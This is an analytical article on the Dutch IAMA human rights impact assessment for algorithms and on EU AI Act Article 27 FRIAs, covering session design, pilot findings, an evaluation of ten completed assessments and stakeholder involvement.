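In version 2 of the IAMA, Gerards and colleagues, including Muis, tell users that it is a tool for dialogue, reflection and decision-making rather than a tick-list. Outside evaluators examined ten completed IAMAs and found that every organisation had managed to start an ethical discussion, but six of the documents had many incomplete or irrelevant answers. That is a problem for Article 27, because the regulator receives only the document.

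### How version 2 organises the discussion

Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people in one room. It must include the project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, and at least two people should understand the technology well enough to question it. If the only expert is the person who built the model, nobody else can challenge what they say about it.

A discussion leader with no stake in the case keeps the group on schedule. Straatman said in a 2024 government interview that this person can come from inside the organisation but has to be objective, so the project manager should not take the role.

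The team should spread the work over several meetings, ideally one or two weeks apart. One suggested plan is two hours on the purpose and the technology, two hours on how staff will use the algorithm and the first questions on human rights, and a final hour once the lawyer has done any legal research. Straatman and colleagues explain that if the team does everything in one day, feelings can run high and there is no time to cool off or to invite someone the group turns out to need. One person types each answer on a shared screen, and the others approve it before moving on. If they can't answer a question, they record an action point and name someone to deal with it.

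Gerards and colleagues also advise teams to do the IAMA while they can still make changes, rather than right before a delivery deadline. Article 27 only requires deployers to finish the assessment before first use, so a city could complete its FRIA the day before launch, after signing the contract and training its staff. When a city buys a ready-made system, the useful time to do the assessment is before the purchase.

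Afterwards, an accountable official decides on the team's advice. Straatman gave Rotterdam as a good example. The city does a short pre-scan of every algorithm to see whether it needs an IAMA, and someone has to sign off on the results. She said that in other organisations an IAMA often remains a one-off exercise.

ENNHRI, the European network of national human rights institutions, reports that an IAMA in Rotterdam concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system, because of doubts about its transparency and legality. It is unclear how often this happens. Blijden and colleagues planned to ask organisations whether an IAMA had ever led them to reject an algorithm, but did not publish any answers. In the version 2 flowchart, an IAMA counts as successfully completed only if the weighing of rights favours the algorithm, even though a team that decides against an algorithm has also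 done its job.

### The obstacles Muis sees

The four obstacles Muis listed in July 2024 (knowledge, responsibility, the definition of high risk, and time) had all come up in the pilots she and her colleagues reported on two weeks earlier. Some organisations couldn't tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm. Several believed the IAMA was only for AI systems the AI Act defines as high-risk. Some had not worked out why they were doing an IAMA, so it was unclear who would own the document or what decision it would inform. Others wanted to take part but did not have the staff until 2024.

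Muis's list and the pilot report draw on much the same experience, so they do not confirm each other. The later evaluation by Blijden and colleagues, which found similar problems, is better evidence. Most of the organisations had no clear rule for when to start an IAMA, and completing one took from a week to a year and a half. In six of the ten documents, the team had not properly explained who would be responsible for the algorithm once it was finished.

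Muis ended her talk by describing the IAMA as one of a range of measures. She called for a "mature ecosystem" with educated lawmakers who pass sensible legislation, organisations that use technology responsibly, and inspectorates, laboratories and trusted third parties that can check those organisations' work. On this view, an internal assessment needs external review.

Article 27 provides only some of this outside checking. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, expect market surveillance authorities to judge whether a deployer has balanced the different rights properly, unless a case goes to court. They also point out that the Act contains no explicit penalty for breaching Article 27. A regulator with few staff and no clear sanction may do little more than file the forms it receives.

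### Fifteen pilots run by the IAMA's own makers

Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde guided the 15 pilots in 2023 for the Interior Ministry. They first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, so they opened the project to other bodies. The final group included the tax authority, the military police and two provinces. The standard format was five hours of discussion, with three to twenty people at a session.

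Straatman and colleagues report that initially sceptical participants were "always positively surprised afterwards". Participants valued hearing how colleagues from other fields looked at the same algorithm. They also complained that the process took too long, that some questions were irrelevant or unclear, and that they couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. Several outside developers said they would have to charge their clients for the extra hours.

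The recommendations fall into seven groups:

- **Preparation:** use the IAMA only for high-risk algorithms, develop a quick scan to identify them, and agree on the purpose and owner of the document in advance.
- **Sessions:** meet in person, with four to eight people.
- **Supervision:** appoint an independent process supervisor, and look into a government-wide pool of trainers for smaller organisations.
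- **Form and content:** clarify ambiguous questions and integrate the IAMA with the DPIA.
- **Follow-up:** store the completed document centrally and keep it up to date.
- **Sharing knowledge:** help organisations learn from each other, for example when several municipalities use the same algorithm.
- **Law:** explore how to align the IAMA with the FRIA, together with the EU's AI Office.

Straatman and colleagues were studying their own tool, and the two organisations that led the sessions also collected the feedback. Promoting the IAMA was one of the project's official aims. The researchers acknowledge that all participants were volunteers, which may have made the feedback more positive and reduced the chance of testing a very controversial algorithm. The complaints are more convincing than the praise because the researchers had little reason to exaggerate them.

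Their advice on supervision also serves the interests of Data School, which offers its own moderators. But a government-wide pool would give small municipalities an alternative to hiring Data School's moderators.

A more basic limit of the pilots is that Utrecht's supervisors did not normally have access to the completed documents. They could find out whether people thought the process was useful, but not whether the answers were good.

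### What the completed documents look like

Blijden and colleagues, from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, rated the answers to all 57 items in each of the ten IAMAs that the five organisations had shared, 570 in total. An answer was "complete" if it covered every element of the question with clear reasons, "sufficient" if it was brief, and "incomplete" if it was missing or off the point. "Other" was mainly for answers they couldn't read and questions that were not relevant to the case. They also interviewed the organisations and looked at six privacy assessments.

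| Part of the IAMA (version 1) | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four IAMAs were of high quality, while the other six consisted largely of short answers in keywords. Some teams answered a question about data quality by naming who checked it, without giving the result. Several answered "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm.

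Blijden and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent IAMAs in general. Organisations that were confident in their work may also have been more willing to share it. The ratings measure only whether an answer addressed the question and fitted the rest of the document, so a complete answer could still be factually wrong. All ten IAMAs used version 1, and nobody has yet published a similar evaluation of version 2.

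The human rights part varied most, and every organisation found it the hardest. In the best documents, the team named each right and the relevant law, looked at the effect from the affected person's point of view, gave evidence that the algorithm would work, and considered alternatives, including ones without technology. Weaker documents most often fell short on necessity, because the team had not looked for alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some teams defended an algorithm only by saying it was better than the old method, which isn't enough. An algorithm that flags 100 people, 4 of whom have committed fraud, beats a method that finds 3, but it still puts 96 innocent people under suspicion.

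Gaps in the earlier answers made this part worse. In three IAMAs, the team never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, and without that nobody can judge whether it is necessary. A chatbot that staff can use for almost anything has the same difficulty, so version 2 advises teams to define specific uses for it before they begin.

Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to consult an outside specialist. Four of the five had someone to guide the process, but Blijden and colleagues could not always link this guidance to better answers, because it mainly covered how to run the sessions. A good moderator can get people talking, but the group also needs someone who knows the relevant law, such as the law on equal treatment.

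In version 2, Gerards and colleagues say that a lawyer who can research fundamental rights is indispensable for Part 4, but their table of roles allows a privacy officer or data protection officer to take the lawyer's place. ENNHRI warns against leaving a FRIA entirely to data protection officers, since it has to cover many rights besides data protection. The evaluation supports that warning. The privacy assessments were all reasonable to excellent, but a thorough one could accompany a hastily completed IAMA.

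### A good discussion can leave a poor document

All five organisations told Blijden and colleagues that the IAMA had helped them start an ethical discussion, which they had rarely or never had before. The evaluators conclude that an incomplete document can give a misleading picture of the discussion that took place. An excellent IAMA can also mislead, because one or two specialists may have written it in an organisation where hardly anyone else thinks about the risks.

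A regulator would find it hard to tell these cases apart. An organisation that argued for hours but wrote down only keywords would look careless next to one that hired a consultant to write a polished text. The discussion also doesn't help anyone who was not there. ENNHRI argues that people need access to a FRIA's main findings to judge whether a system has harmed them and to seek redress, and it wants deployers to publish those findings in public registers.

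The IAMA's makers have been ambivalent about its value as evidence. In their 2024 report, Straatman and colleagues called it "insufficient as a tool for accountability", because a favourable outcome does not automatically mean that an organisation should go ahead. In an interview published the same day, Straatman said that the completed form provides "the accountability documentation". These statements are compatible if the form is meant to show how an organisation reached its decision, which requires it to include the reasons, but not to prove that the decision was right.

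Version 2 tells teams to record their main considerations and choices as well as their answers. If they do, the regulator will see much more of the discussion. They should also write down serious objections, which can easily disappear from a text that everyone has to approve.

### Shorter forms or deeper assessments

Version 1 was 95 pages long, though Straatman says about three quarters of that was explanation. Participants in both studies wanted fewer questions. They also complained that the IAMA overlapped with the DPIA, so they often had to give nearly the same answer twice.

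Version 2 is easier to use but not really shorter. The questionnaire has 52 pages, many of them mostly space for answers, and the separate explanatory document has almost 50. The technical part now has 18 questions instead of 23, and teams can skip several depending on whether their algorithm learns from data. They can also copy text from existing documents, as long as they check that it is correct and fits the question.

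Others think the assessments do not go deep enough. During the pilots, Rijks ICT Gilde's supervisors found that the questions were often fairly superficial and that there was too little time to examine matters such as data quality. Their Utrecht colleagues thought organisations should do this work themselves after the sessions. Blijden and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on efficiency can reduce joint reflection. They argue that slow and difficult discussions help people weigh rights carefully.

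Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue that AI could affect every substantive right in the EU Charter, not only the 23 that the AI Act mentions, and that a FRIA should consider how different disadvantages combine. A hiring program might be fair on average to women and to migrants but still reject migrant women more often. A team that checked each group separately would miss this. But checking combinations takes more data and expertise, and the organisations in the evaluation were already short of staff time.

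These demands conflict less than they seem, because the complaints about length mostly concern repetition, especially in the technical part, while the most serious gaps are in the reasoning about rights. Blijden and colleagues therefore recommend cutting duplicate questions and giving Part 4 more attention. They also support a quick scan, so that organisations don't spend weeks on a simple algorithm with little effect on anyone. The scan can help an organisation decide whether to do a voluntary IAMA, but it cannot exempt a deployer from a legally required FRIA.

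ENNHRI suggests that an assessment start by asking whether the organisation needs AI at all. It wants the official template to include "zero questions" about whether the system is the best solution, what the alternatives are and what would happen without it. Asking these questions early could save time, because a team that finds a simpler solution can stop assessing the algorithm.

### The people whom the algorithm affects

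Blijden and colleagues found that teams too often completed the IAMA from their own organisation's point of view. In four of the ten documents, the answers about effects on citizens were incomplete. Even in the sessions on human rights, people tended to argue from their own position, and they sometimes turned quickly to how the algorithm might benefit rights. Some organisations said they didn't know how to involve the public in practice.

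Van den Berg and van Berkel (2025), in *Algoritmes in actie*, a Data School booklet that Muis helped edit, describe what a team can miss. A municipality carried out an IAMA on its parking scan cars and took measures to protect privacy, such as not linking number plates to individuals, but disabled drivers could still be worse off. If a disabled child has several carers, for example, the family may have to link the parking card to a different car several times a day. A project team is unlikely to think of this unless it talks to people who use the card.

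ENNHRI wants deployers to involve affected people throughout a FRIA, especially those at risk of marginalisation. Recital 96 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, supports this, but neither the final Article 27 nor version 2 of the IAMA requires consultation. Gerards and colleagues suggest that interest groups or citizens' representatives could join the sessions or give their views separately. Giving views separately may be easier for people who are uncomfortable criticising a system in front of the officials and developers responsible for it. The team would need to hear from them before writing its advice, while the plan can still change.
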